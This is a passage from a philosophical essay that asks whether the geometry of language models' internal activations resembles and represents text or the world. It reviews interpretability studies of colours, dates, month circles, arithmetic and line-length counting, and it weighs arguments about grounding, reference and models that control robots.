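Another difference is that a language model seems to keep track of far more features than it has units. A feature here is anything the network registers about the text, such as its language or the month it mentions. According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions are only nearly perpendicular, which leaves room for many more of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, extended the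 hypothesis to features that need several dimensions. In their version, an activation pattern $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i \mathbf{V}_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and the matrix $\mathbf{V}_i$ places it in its own small part of the space. Most features are absent from any given pattern.

This makes straight-line distance hard to interpret. Suppose that the first two numbers in a pattern encode the month, and the third is 5 in a recipe and −5 in a contract. January in a recipe is (1, 0, 5), January in a contract is (1, 0, −5), and July in a recipe is (−1, 0, 5). The two Januaries are 10 apart, while January and July in recipes are only 2 apart. The distances between patterns match the calendar only if we ignore the third number.

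Researchers can isolate the relevant part of the space in several ways. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of patterns varies most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each pattern from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers need these methods, but having more places to look for a match also makes accidental matches easier to find.

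The network itself also ignores parts of a pattern, through a mechanism called attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention head compares the pattern $\mathbf{a}$ at the current token with the pattern $\mathbf{b}$ at an earlier one by calculating a score:

$$s(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=(\mathbf{W}_Q\,\mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{b})$$

The matrices $\mathbf{W}_Q$ and $\mathbf{W}_K$ contain learned weights. The higher a token's score relative to the scores of other tokens, the more information the head passes on from it. If the matrices keep only the first two numbers in the calendar example, the score is 1 for the two Januaries and −1 for January and July, whatever kind of text they come from.

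An attention head applies its weights to patterns before comparing them, so it doesn't respond to the plain distance between them, and two patterns can be alike for one head and unlike for another. O'Brien and Opie's definition allows relations other than distance. But a relation that appears only after a head has applied its weights may not meet the independence condition, which requires the relation to hold among the patterns themselves.

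### Colours, places and years

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether models trained only on text arrange colour words to match how people see the colours. They located 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then put the terms into simple sentences and recorded the activation patterns in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

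Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is based on whether the model and CIELAB agree, for any two pairs of colours, on which pair is more alike. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. In sentences with a fixed form, such as "the skirt is red", the best layer of BERT scored 0.24, which means agreement in about 62% of comparisons, and the best layer of ELECTRA scored 0.23. The match is weak but real, since shuffling the colours removed it. It came mostly from broad groups of similar colours, and the order within the groups did not match consistently.

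Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, and a table of which words occur near each other scored 0.17. Part of the arrangement of colour words is therefore present in word statistics, without a deep network. Abdou and colleagues did not change any activations, so their study shows only resemblance.

A better-known study is Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which looked for maps and timelines in the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places and events through each model and recorded the pattern at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a table of weights $\mathbf{W}$ that predicts coordinates or dates from the patterns:

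$$\hat{\mathbf{W}}=\arg\min_{\mathbf{W}}\;\|\mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{W}\|^2$$

Each row of $\mathbf{A}$ is the pattern for one name, and the same row of $\mathbf{Y}$ gives its latitude and longitude or its date. $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights, which is meant to stop the probe from memorising individual names. According to *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), the places came from the whole world, the United States and New York City, and linear probes appeared adequate when compared with more complicated ones. Williams adds that an event between two others in time tends to produce an intermediate level of activity along the probe's direction.

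The match is between a map and two directions in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe finds these directions because they trained it on the correct answers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that later parts of the network depend on it.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposed a more exact account of how distances in activation space could match distances in a domain. They study manifolds, which here are mostly curves that activation patterns follow as a quantity such as the date changes. The distance between two points on a curve can be measured in a straight line or along the curve. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. In a straight line, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months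 are 2 apart, so a six-month gap is only 3.9 times as long as a one-month gap. Measured around the circle, the six-month gap is exactly six times as long.

Their theorem explains when distance along the curve will match the domain. Scale every pattern to length 1, and suppose that the cosine of the angle between two patterns is some smooth function $g$ of $d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the things in the domain. For things that are close together, the cosine is about $1+g'(0)\,d^2$, where $g'(0)$ is negative. The squared distance between two patterns of length 1 is 2 minus twice the cosine, so

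$$\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|\approx\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$$

Small steps along the curve are therefore proportional to small steps in the domain. Because these steps add up, longer distances along the curve are also proportional to distances in the domain, even if straight-line distances between its points are not.

Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colour names in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. Colours formed a loop in the usual order of hues, but the distances fitted only weakly.

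The years came out in almost perfect order, and the distances between them matched a logarithmic scale, $\log(2019-\text{year})$, with a correlation of 0.99, rather than the number of years separating them. On this scale, the distance from 1900 to 1950 is 0.55 and the distance from 1950 to 1999 is 1.24, so the second half of the century takes up more than twice as much of the curve as the first.

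GPT-2's patterns thus resemble the calendar in their order but not in their distances. Modell and colleagues had a reason to try the logarithmic scale, since recent years appeared more spread out and OpenAI released the model in 2019. But a researcher who can try one scale after another will usually find one that fits, so a good fit is less impressive. Modell and colleagues did not intervene on the patterns, so this is also evidence only of resemblance.

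### Months on a circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether a model uses such a shape. They trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Mistral 7B and used existing ones for GPT-2, then looked for groups of dictionary entries that point in similar directions. In both models, they found groups in which the days of the week and the months of the year form a circle in the right order. Such shapes were not common. They examined 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and couldn't say why so few had an obvious meaning.

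They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10, close to the 7 and 12 that random guessing would give on average. GPT-2 therefore has a structure that matches the week but can't use it for this task.

To test the other two models, Engels and colleagues moved the pattern for one day, such as Monday, to the point on the circle for another, such as Thursday. They set everything else about the pattern to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole pattern with one from a prompt about Thursday.

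The experiment shows that a pattern's position on the circle affects the answer, but not that the arrangement of the positions does. Suppose the later layers treat the seven points as separate labels and use a stored list of answers to the 49 questions. Moving the pattern to Thursday's point would still produce Thursday's answers, even if the days were in a random order around the circle. For the arrangement to matter, the network would have to do something like rotate the pattern two-sevenths of the way around the circle to get from Monday to Wednesday.

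This was a natural guess, because small networks trained only on this kind of cyclical arithmetic do use circles to add. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested it in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model instead computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to the answer. To find the month six months after August, for example, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

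Part of Feucht and colleagues' evidence is where the circle of months appears. The model combines the month and the number at layer 18, at the last token of the question. The researchers could find the circle at the word "August", but could not reliably find it at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

They also copied the part of the activity pattern that carries the result from one problem into another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from the question about August into an addition problem made the model answer 14, and never made a month more likely. The model sometimes had the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. When it got a months question wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the result into an addition problem produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

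The circle of months matches the calendar, but the model does not find the answer by moving around it. The addition depends on the order of the numbers 1 to 12, which the months share. This match between circle and calendar is the kind of by-product that Williams warns about. That doesn't contradict the experiment by Engels and colleagues, because the model still has to get the number 8 from its pattern for August, which lies on the circle.

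The adding step uses circles of numbers. The model encodes a number $n$ as a set of angles $2\pi n/T$, one for each of the periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50$ and $100$. With a period of 10, the number 14 is four-tenths of the way round the circle, at the same point as 4 and 24. With a period of 2, it shares a point with every other even number. Periods longer than 10 distinguish 14 from 24.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that part of the layer. Each group of these units handles one period, and their combined output points to the angle for the correct sum. Switching off all 28 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. Switching off just the two units for odd and even numbers shifted some of the model's probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong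 parity.

This is good evidence that the model uses a resemblance in its processing, because the units combine the angles according to how the numbers are related. However, to change the model's answer by changing the angles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that other activity also affects the answer. They studied only addition in a single model, so other models may work differently.

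Engels and colleagues discuss a similar reason for caution from an earlier study by Michael Hanna and colleagues. In GPT-2, the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape, but Hanna and colleagues found that this shape had no causal effect on how the model compares numbers.

### Moving along a curve

The circle of months reappears at the last token before the model answers, and it does affect the answer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this late stage, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Some of them also worked on the addition study.

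For each question, the model gives a probability to every possible answer. Asked for the day four days after Monday, it gives most of the probability to Friday and a little to Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how different two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, are by the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\|$$

They averaged the activation patterns for all questions with the same answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and did the same for the probabilities. The table shows how strongly distances in activation space correlate with distances along the curve of probabilities.

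| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Laakso and Cottrell used straight-line distance for their small networks, but here it would have missed much of the match. However, these figures compare the model's activations with its own outputs, not with the calendar. The network computes those outputs from the activations only a few layers later, so the two should agree to some extent.

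The interventions are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the pattern from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's answer changed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, whereas in a straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. For weekdays, the straight path scored 0.93 and the curved path 0.34 on a measure of how far the model's outputs strayed from those it gives naturally. The difference was similar for the other tasks. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same contrast in a model whose activations encode the mean of a range of numbers, from 300 to 700.

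Most of the patterns on these paths lie between the averages for two familiar answers, and the model responds to them with something in between. A list of seven labels couldn't explain this, so the arrangement of the patterns affects the output. However, nobody trained the model to move gradually from Monday to Thursday, so the experiment doesn't establish that the arrangement helps the model succeed at any task.

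Another of their experiments comes closer to this. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words at random to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbouring squares. To predict the next word, the model has to know which squares are neighbours. Its activation patterns for the words came to form a grid-like surface. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's outputs, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.90. The researchers could also move the model's prediction up and down the grid without moving it sideways. The relations among the patterns therefore match relations that matter to the task, but the researchers did not test whether scrambling the grid made the predictions worse.

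The grid bulged because the random walk visits the inner squares more often than the outer ones. The same paper has a clearer example of geometry that departs from its domain. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video of a car in a valley, with a wall at one end of the track and a goal at the other. The network's patterns for the two ends were close together, apparently because both ends look unlike the rest of the track, so the patterns reflected how places look as well as where they are.

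In that experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the network's "behaviour", a set of probabilities for the car's position, from distances between its activation patterns, so a match between activations and behaviour was largely built in. The predicted pictures are better evidence. When the researchers moved the activation pattern along the curve, the car climbed the hill smoothly, but when they moved it in a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

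### Counting the characters in a line

The best evidence that a language model uses a resemblance comes from an unglamorous task. Many documents have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues such a document must predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. (Anthropic posted the first version of the study in October 2025.)

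The task is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens, not characters. In one example, lines can be up to 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42, so the word "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not. The model has to compute the length of the current line and the width of earlier ones, estimate the space left, and compare it with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation patterns for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages lie close to a twisting curve that spans only six dimensions. The researchers also found ten features that are each active over part of the range, much as a rat's place cells are each active in part of its surroundings.

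The counts lie on a curve, although a linear probe could predict them with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That result alone would not reveal the curve. The curve helps an attention head detect when the count and the width are nearly equal. If each were a single number on a line, a head that multiplied them would get a product that grew with both, and it could not pick out the cases where they are close.

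A curve makes this possible. Suppose, to simplify, that a count of $i$ characters is a point on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and a width of $k$ is at $2k$ degrees. An attention head that turns every count forward by 10 degrees then gives the score

$$s=\cos\big(2(k-i-5)\big)$$

With a width of 50, the score is 0.64 at a count of 20 and 0.99 at 42, and it is highest at 45, just before the line is full. The same rotation works for any width.

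Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that work in roughly this way. Before a head applies its weights, the cosine between the directions for count and width is at most about 0.25, even when the two numbers are equal. Afterward, the cosine is almost 1 where the count is slightly smaller than the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. The model encodes this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

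The interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that carry the count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. Replacing the average pattern for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model ended the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found a kind of optical illusion. In files that record code changes, the characters "@@" mark a new starting point. Inserting them into ordinary text drew the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

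This result comes closer than the others to meeting the use and success conditions. A head applies the same linear transformation to every count, so a lookup table would not explain how it works. In a six-dimensional space, what a linear transformation does to six independent patterns determines what it does to all the others, so the head can't treat 150 counts as 150 separate cases. It can line them all up with the right widths only because the two curves have similar shapes. If the counts were scrambled along their curve, each would still have a distinct pattern, but no single linear transformation could line them up with the widths.

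The result also partly answers the worry about independence. Counts and widths align closely only after the head applies its weights, so O'Brien and Opie would have to class that alignment as functional. But the patterns already have the counts in order along the curve before any head acts on them, and the weights add an offset and use that order.

Even here, the straight-line distance between two patterns is a poor guide to the difference between the counts they represent. As two counts get further apart, their patterns become less alike, then slightly more alike again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this rippling is unavoidable when a network packs many distinct points into a few dimensions, because the curve has to bend back towards itself. The patterns resemble the counts in their order along the curve and in the distances between close neighbours, but not in every distance.

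### Agreement between domains and between models

The heads that detect the end of a line compare one curve with another of similar shape. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models often give related subjects similar arrangements. They credit the idea to Shepard and Chipman's work on second-order isomorphism.

Their main example pairs words for states of water with temperatures in degrees. For each word or temperature, they found the direction in activation space that makes the model generate text about it. They then looked at "moves" from a colder item to a warmer one, such as from "icy water" to "boiling water" and the corresponding move from 1 °C to 100 °C. If two moves among the water words are similar, the corresponding moves among the temperatures should be similar too.

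In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the correlation was 0.62. Any pairing of words with temperatures would produce some correlation, because two moves that start or end at the same item tend to be similar. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the pairing, the average correlation was 0.31, but fewer than 5% of the shuffled pairings exceeded 0.41, so the match is well above chance. Corresponding moves were almost perpendicular, so the match does not come from a shared direction for "warmer".

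They found similar matches for three metaphors, including the one that treats arguments as wars, although their training sentences used "attack" and "defend" only in the literal sense. The match between ideas and food was less robust, and at one layer it lost statistical significance when they removed a single weak pair. For analogies between professions, only 2 of 10 pairs clearly matched. The temperature and metaphor results also appeared in two larger models, OLMo and Qwen.

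Cowley and colleagues suspect that such arrangements let the model make comparisons with little computation, as they do for the heads that count characters, but they say that showing that the model uses them would require tracing its processing. So far, the evidence shows only a resemblance between two parts of an activation space. The two would still match if the model arranged both water words and temperatures wrongly in the same way.

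A similar limit applies to agreement between models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on a common way of arranging what they represent. Cowley and colleagues expect only partial convergence, with different models arranging strongly related concepts similarly but placing unrelated ones more or less freely. They say this is close to what Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 after re-examining the hypothesis.

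If models do converge, they may be converging on something other than the domain. Suppose that another model spaced the years as GPT-2 does. The distances between 1900, 1950 and 1999 in one model would have a correlation of 1 with those in the other, but only 0.82 with the actual numbers of years. Both models would stretch out recent decades, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. Agreement is stronger evidence of convergence on the domain when the models have learned from different kinds of input, because the input alone is less likely to explain it. In one such test, Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks agreed only weakly.

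Two models can also have similar arrangements of activations but use them differently. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both arrange the days of the week in a circle, but only Mistral 7B can compute which day is two days after Monday.

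## Whether a language model's states resemble text or the world

O'Brien and Opie hold that a trained network's states represent its task domain, the things it learned to deal with. A language model learns to predict text, so its task domain seems to be text. Yet many of the resemblances researchers have found are with things outside language, such as places, dates and colours.

### Three possible domains

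The relations among a language model's activation patterns for "Australia", "Canberra" and "Sydney" could mirror word use, since people probably write "Australia" near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra". They could mirror people's concepts, in which Sydney may be the more typical Australian city. Or they could mirror Australia itself, where Canberra is the capital.

Word use is the obvious candidate for what a language model's states resemble, because the model learned by predicting words. In the clearest case of exploited resemblance in a language model, the states resemble the count of characters in a line, which is also a feature of text. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that these models capture the modal structure of natural language, which is roughly what can and can't occur in it. But they ask whether the models are good scientific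 models of language, which is a different question from what the states represent for the model itself.

The colour-naming network is a precedent for saying that a language model's states resemble people's concepts. Its hidden layer grouped colours as people classify them, and people had supplied the labels. Everything a text-only model learns about Australia likewise comes from what people have written. Townsend found that colour networks arranged the same spectra differently when they had to name a different property. This supports the view that the domain a network represents depends on its task, but it leaves open how to describe a language model's task.

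### Whether resemblance carries over from text

The usual argument for the world goes through text:

1. Relations among a model's activation patterns mirror relations among words in text.
2. Relations among words in text mirror relations among things in the world.
3. So relations among the activation patterns mirror relations among things in the world.

Let $f$ pair patterns with words and $h$ pair words with things. If $r(a,b)$ implies $s(f(a),f(b))$, and $s(x,y)$ implies $q(h(x),h(y))$, then

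$$r(a,b)\;\Rightarrow\; q\big(h(f(a)),\,h(f(b))\big)$$

This works only if both matches preserve the same relation $s$. O'Brien and Opie's definition requires only some relations to match, so the two matches may preserve different ones. For example, a model's patterns might preserve which city names rhyme, while text preserves which cities are near each other.

Imperfect matches cause a similar problem. Suppose distances between activation patterns correlate at 0.7 with some measure of distance in text, and that measure correlates at 0.7 with distance in the world. The correlation between activation distances and distances in the world could then be anything from about 0 to 1. If the first two correlations were 0.9, the third would be at least 0.62. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each relation.

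In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues studied how models represent time and place. They found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them, and that the same is true of historical years. They proved that this regularity makes the months form a loop and the years an open curve in word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from which words occur together. Months and years form similar shapes in large language models.

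Their mathematics also shows what gets lost. For years, they model the link between two words as $e^{-d/\sigma}$, where $d$ is the time between the years and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the link fades. If the embedding has enough dimensions, the distance between the two words is

$$\sqrt{2-2e^{-d/\sigma}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 years. Consecutive years are then 0.44 apart in the embedding, and years that are 4 apart are 0.81 apart, which is less than twice as far. The distances for gaps of 50 and 100 years both round to 1.41. Both steps preserve the order of nearby years but not the proportions between gaps, and long gaps become almost indistinguishable.

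Text conveys other relations only weakly. Trott reports in *Language models and the ineffable* that models trained only on text are somewhat sensitive to whether an event is physically plausible, but less so than people.

Karkada and colleagues also erased every entry that paired two months from their table of word co-occurrences. The months, excluding "May" because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from how the months co-occur with other words, such as "December" with "ski" and "August" with "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but number words didn't work. Their explanation is that the time of year influences the use of many words at once.

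The seasons are the common cause of these patterns, and the embedding recovers the seasons' structure, which supports the view that the model's states resemble the world. But "ski" is a word too, and the embedding was computed only from a table of word counts, which supports the view that the states resemble text. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether a model's states can represent a cause that reaches it only through text.

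### Discovered and imposed structure

Another approach is to ask whether networks discover structure or their design imposes it. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) classifies machine-learning papers by whether they treat structure as discovered or imposed, and whether they treat units and features as things in their own right or as mere nodes in a structure. A discovered structure may be an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object.

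Culcu classified three of five papers as structural idealism, the view that humans construct structures. Of the other two, Culcu classified one as eliminative structuralism, the view that only structures exist, and one as non-eliminative structuralism, the view that entities exist but are defined by their place in a structure. Culcu classified none as structural realism, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them.

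These labels describe researchers' attitudes, so they can't show what a network's states resemble. Culcu coded all five papers alone and chose them partly because they were technically accessible. In the one case described in detail, a main piece of evidence for idealism is a remark about why people want interpretable models, not about where a network's structure comes from.

Culcu notes that different architectures should converge if networks discover real patterns rather than impose structure. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in simple embeddings and large language models, which suggests that the structure comes from the data. But the data are text, so this kind of convergence doesn't show whether the models' states resemble text or the world.

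### The sceptic and the defender

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the sceptical view. People describe regularities in the world, and a language model detects regularities in those descriptions. A person can compare the sentence "snow is white" with snow, but a model can only recombine sentences, which the paper calls "re-quotation". On this view, any match between activations and the world derives from what human writers meant. A sceptic of this kind can accept all the experiments on activation geometry as evidence only that the descriptions were good.

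*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, gives the defender's reply. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model could be connected to uranium in the same way, through what people have written. The form of text also partly reflects the world, since people tend to report events in the order they happened.

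Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a model that learns to predict recordings of everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. It would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it too would learn only from recordings of someone else's contact with things. They accept that a structural match isn't enough to give a state content. They think the state must also carry information about what it represents, and training must have selected it for carrying that information.

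### Williams on models confined to text

Williams asks whether exploited resemblance could connect a language model with the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller challenge such a connection with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then takes one person's place in the conversation. It can reply to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the word with coconuts.

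Resemblance seems to explain how the octopus could represent coconuts, palms and beaches without direct contact with them, because its inner states could still mirror the relations among them. Williams replies that the states might match those relations only because they match word statistics. For the states to represent the world, the system must exploit their match with the world. This means that the system must be sensitive to relations among the states, and its success must depend on the match.

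As evidence of sensitivity, Williams cites a 2024 study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked models for capital cities. At certain layers, the network added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" could produce "Beijing". Often it only moved the right city up the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model may work out the offset from France to Paris and apply it to Poland, which would mean that it uses a relation between patterns.

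Success is harder to connect with the world. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog eats. A text-only model's successes likewise seem to concern only text. Williams answers that we can describe the model's task in more than one way. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is then wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write.

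Williams uses the model's training history to choose between these descriptions. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights according to whether it predicted the next token, so an answer that is false but common counts as a success. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, a second network learns their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. Williams concludes that this can give a model the task of producing true answers, because the truth of such answers helped to shape what the model does.

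This is a reasonable solution, but it is less direct than it seems. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw". A defender can answer that raters normally approve of "Warsaw" because it is the capital. But people normally write "Warsaw" for the same reason, so this answer would also connect pretraining with the facts. The two kinds of training then seem to differ only in degree. Training on whether a program runs or crashes would be a clearer case, because success wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion.

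Williams also allows that a model with only pretraining might use facts about the world as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively make a similar case for models that learn to predict legal moves in a board game, because keeping track of the board helps them predict. This is plausible for board games, where the rules tie each move to the position, but most text has a much looser connection with the facts.

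To find out whether a model uses its activations' match with the world or with word statistics, Williams proposes changing the activations to fit one or the other more closely and seeing which change improves performance more. Countries and their capitals are a good test case because the most frequent pairings, such as Australia with Sydney, may not be the correct ones.

Chen and colleagues had already done part of this in an earlier experiment. They moved cities' activation patterns away from the positions matching the correct latitude and longitude, and two models became much worse at naming the cities' countries. Moving the patterns closer to those positions helped only a little. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues didn't test a rival match between the patterns and word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict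 text.

The proposed comparison depends on what counts as word statistics. If these are simple counts of which words occur together, they link Australia most strongly with Sydney, which isn't its capital, so the structure of text differs from the structure of the world. But after "the capital of Australia is", people usually write "Canberra". If word statistics include the probability of every word in every context, matching them better is the same as predicting text better, and the comparison will always favor text for a pretrained model. The test can show that a model relies on more than simple counts, but it can't rule out every description in terms of text.

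### Behaving selectively towards things

By O'Brien's own test, a vehicle represents an object only if it disposes the system to behave selectively towards that object. The test depends on the system's dispositions, not on how it acquired them. Suppose two models had identical weights, but one had only been pretrained and the other had also been trained with human feedback. Williams could assign them different tasks, and therefore different contents, but O'Brien's test would give the same result for both.

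A pure text predictor responds selectively to text. Changing a single word in the prompt can change the model's output at once, but if Australia moved its capital to Sydney, the output would stay the same until someone put the news into the prompt or the training data. Feedback may make the model more accurate about capitals, but it doesn't give the model a new way to respond to Australia.

However, O'Brien's reply to Koch gives the defender a possible response, because he counts dispositions to make utterances about things as well as dispositions to physically interact with them. This is sensible, since a historian can write about Napoleon but can't physically interact with him. If a model's sentences about Canberra are utterances about Canberra, even a pure text predictor might meet the theory's requirement for representing the city.

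It is difficult to explain why the sentences are about Canberra. O'Brien holds that words relate to things by convention, and he rules out convention as a source of mental content. If readers connect the sentences to Canberra, the model's output is like a map, which represents something only through its users.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words can refer to things without readers supplying the reference. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of the word's use. The words in a model's training data already have such histories. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this but calls the resulting reference derivative, because its source is still human dealings with the world. Rhee adds that a word's history doesn't explain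 how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, which depends on numerical relations inside the model.

Resemblance would then help extend content from words whose reference is already settled. But the history of a public language would fix that reference, rather than the model's own behaviour, so O'Brien would have to count the content as borrowed.

### Models that see, use tools and control robots

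A model connected to a live camera passes O'Brien's test more easily. If someone swaps a red card for a blue one, the model's description changes. This doesn't settle whether its states represent cards or patterns of pixels, because the two change together. A model that uses tools can also respond to things in the world while receiving and producing only text. If it checks a weather service and cancels a picnic booking, its behaviour depends on the forecast and affects the booking.

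Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The robot can succeed in an unfamiliar room only if its movements depend on where things are. This is the kind of selective behaviour O'Brien requires, although the objects here were simulated.

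Kai Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra model to a cheap robot arm and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge in paint. By the fifth attempt, the result was strikingly good. The model's behaviour was selective towards the brushes, the paint and the image, but it did nothing to the bridge itself. Different states in one model may therefore represent different domains. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, similarly argues that a network may contain several kinds of vehicles and formats.

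Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot body doesn't give the model any new power to refer, because training didn't select its states for guiding that body. They contrast such a system with models like Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. Training keeps some of these models' states because they lead to successful actions.

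O'Brien's test makes it harder to assess what attaching a language model to a robot changes. The same command could turn one robot left and another right, so the model's weights don't determine what it is disposed to do to a cup on a table. This counts against saying that the model has the right dispositions before anyone connects it to a robot. It is more natural to assign the disposition to the whole system, including the robot, the controller and any notes from practice. In that case, the system that represents the cup is larger than the language model.

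The robot tests measured performance rather than activations, so they don't show that resemblance explains the success. Researchers could test this by looking for states whose relations to each other match the layout of a room, then scrambling those relations while keeping each object's pattern distinct. If the robot could still name the cup but reached for it in the wrong place, that would be evidence that it relies on a resemblance to the room.
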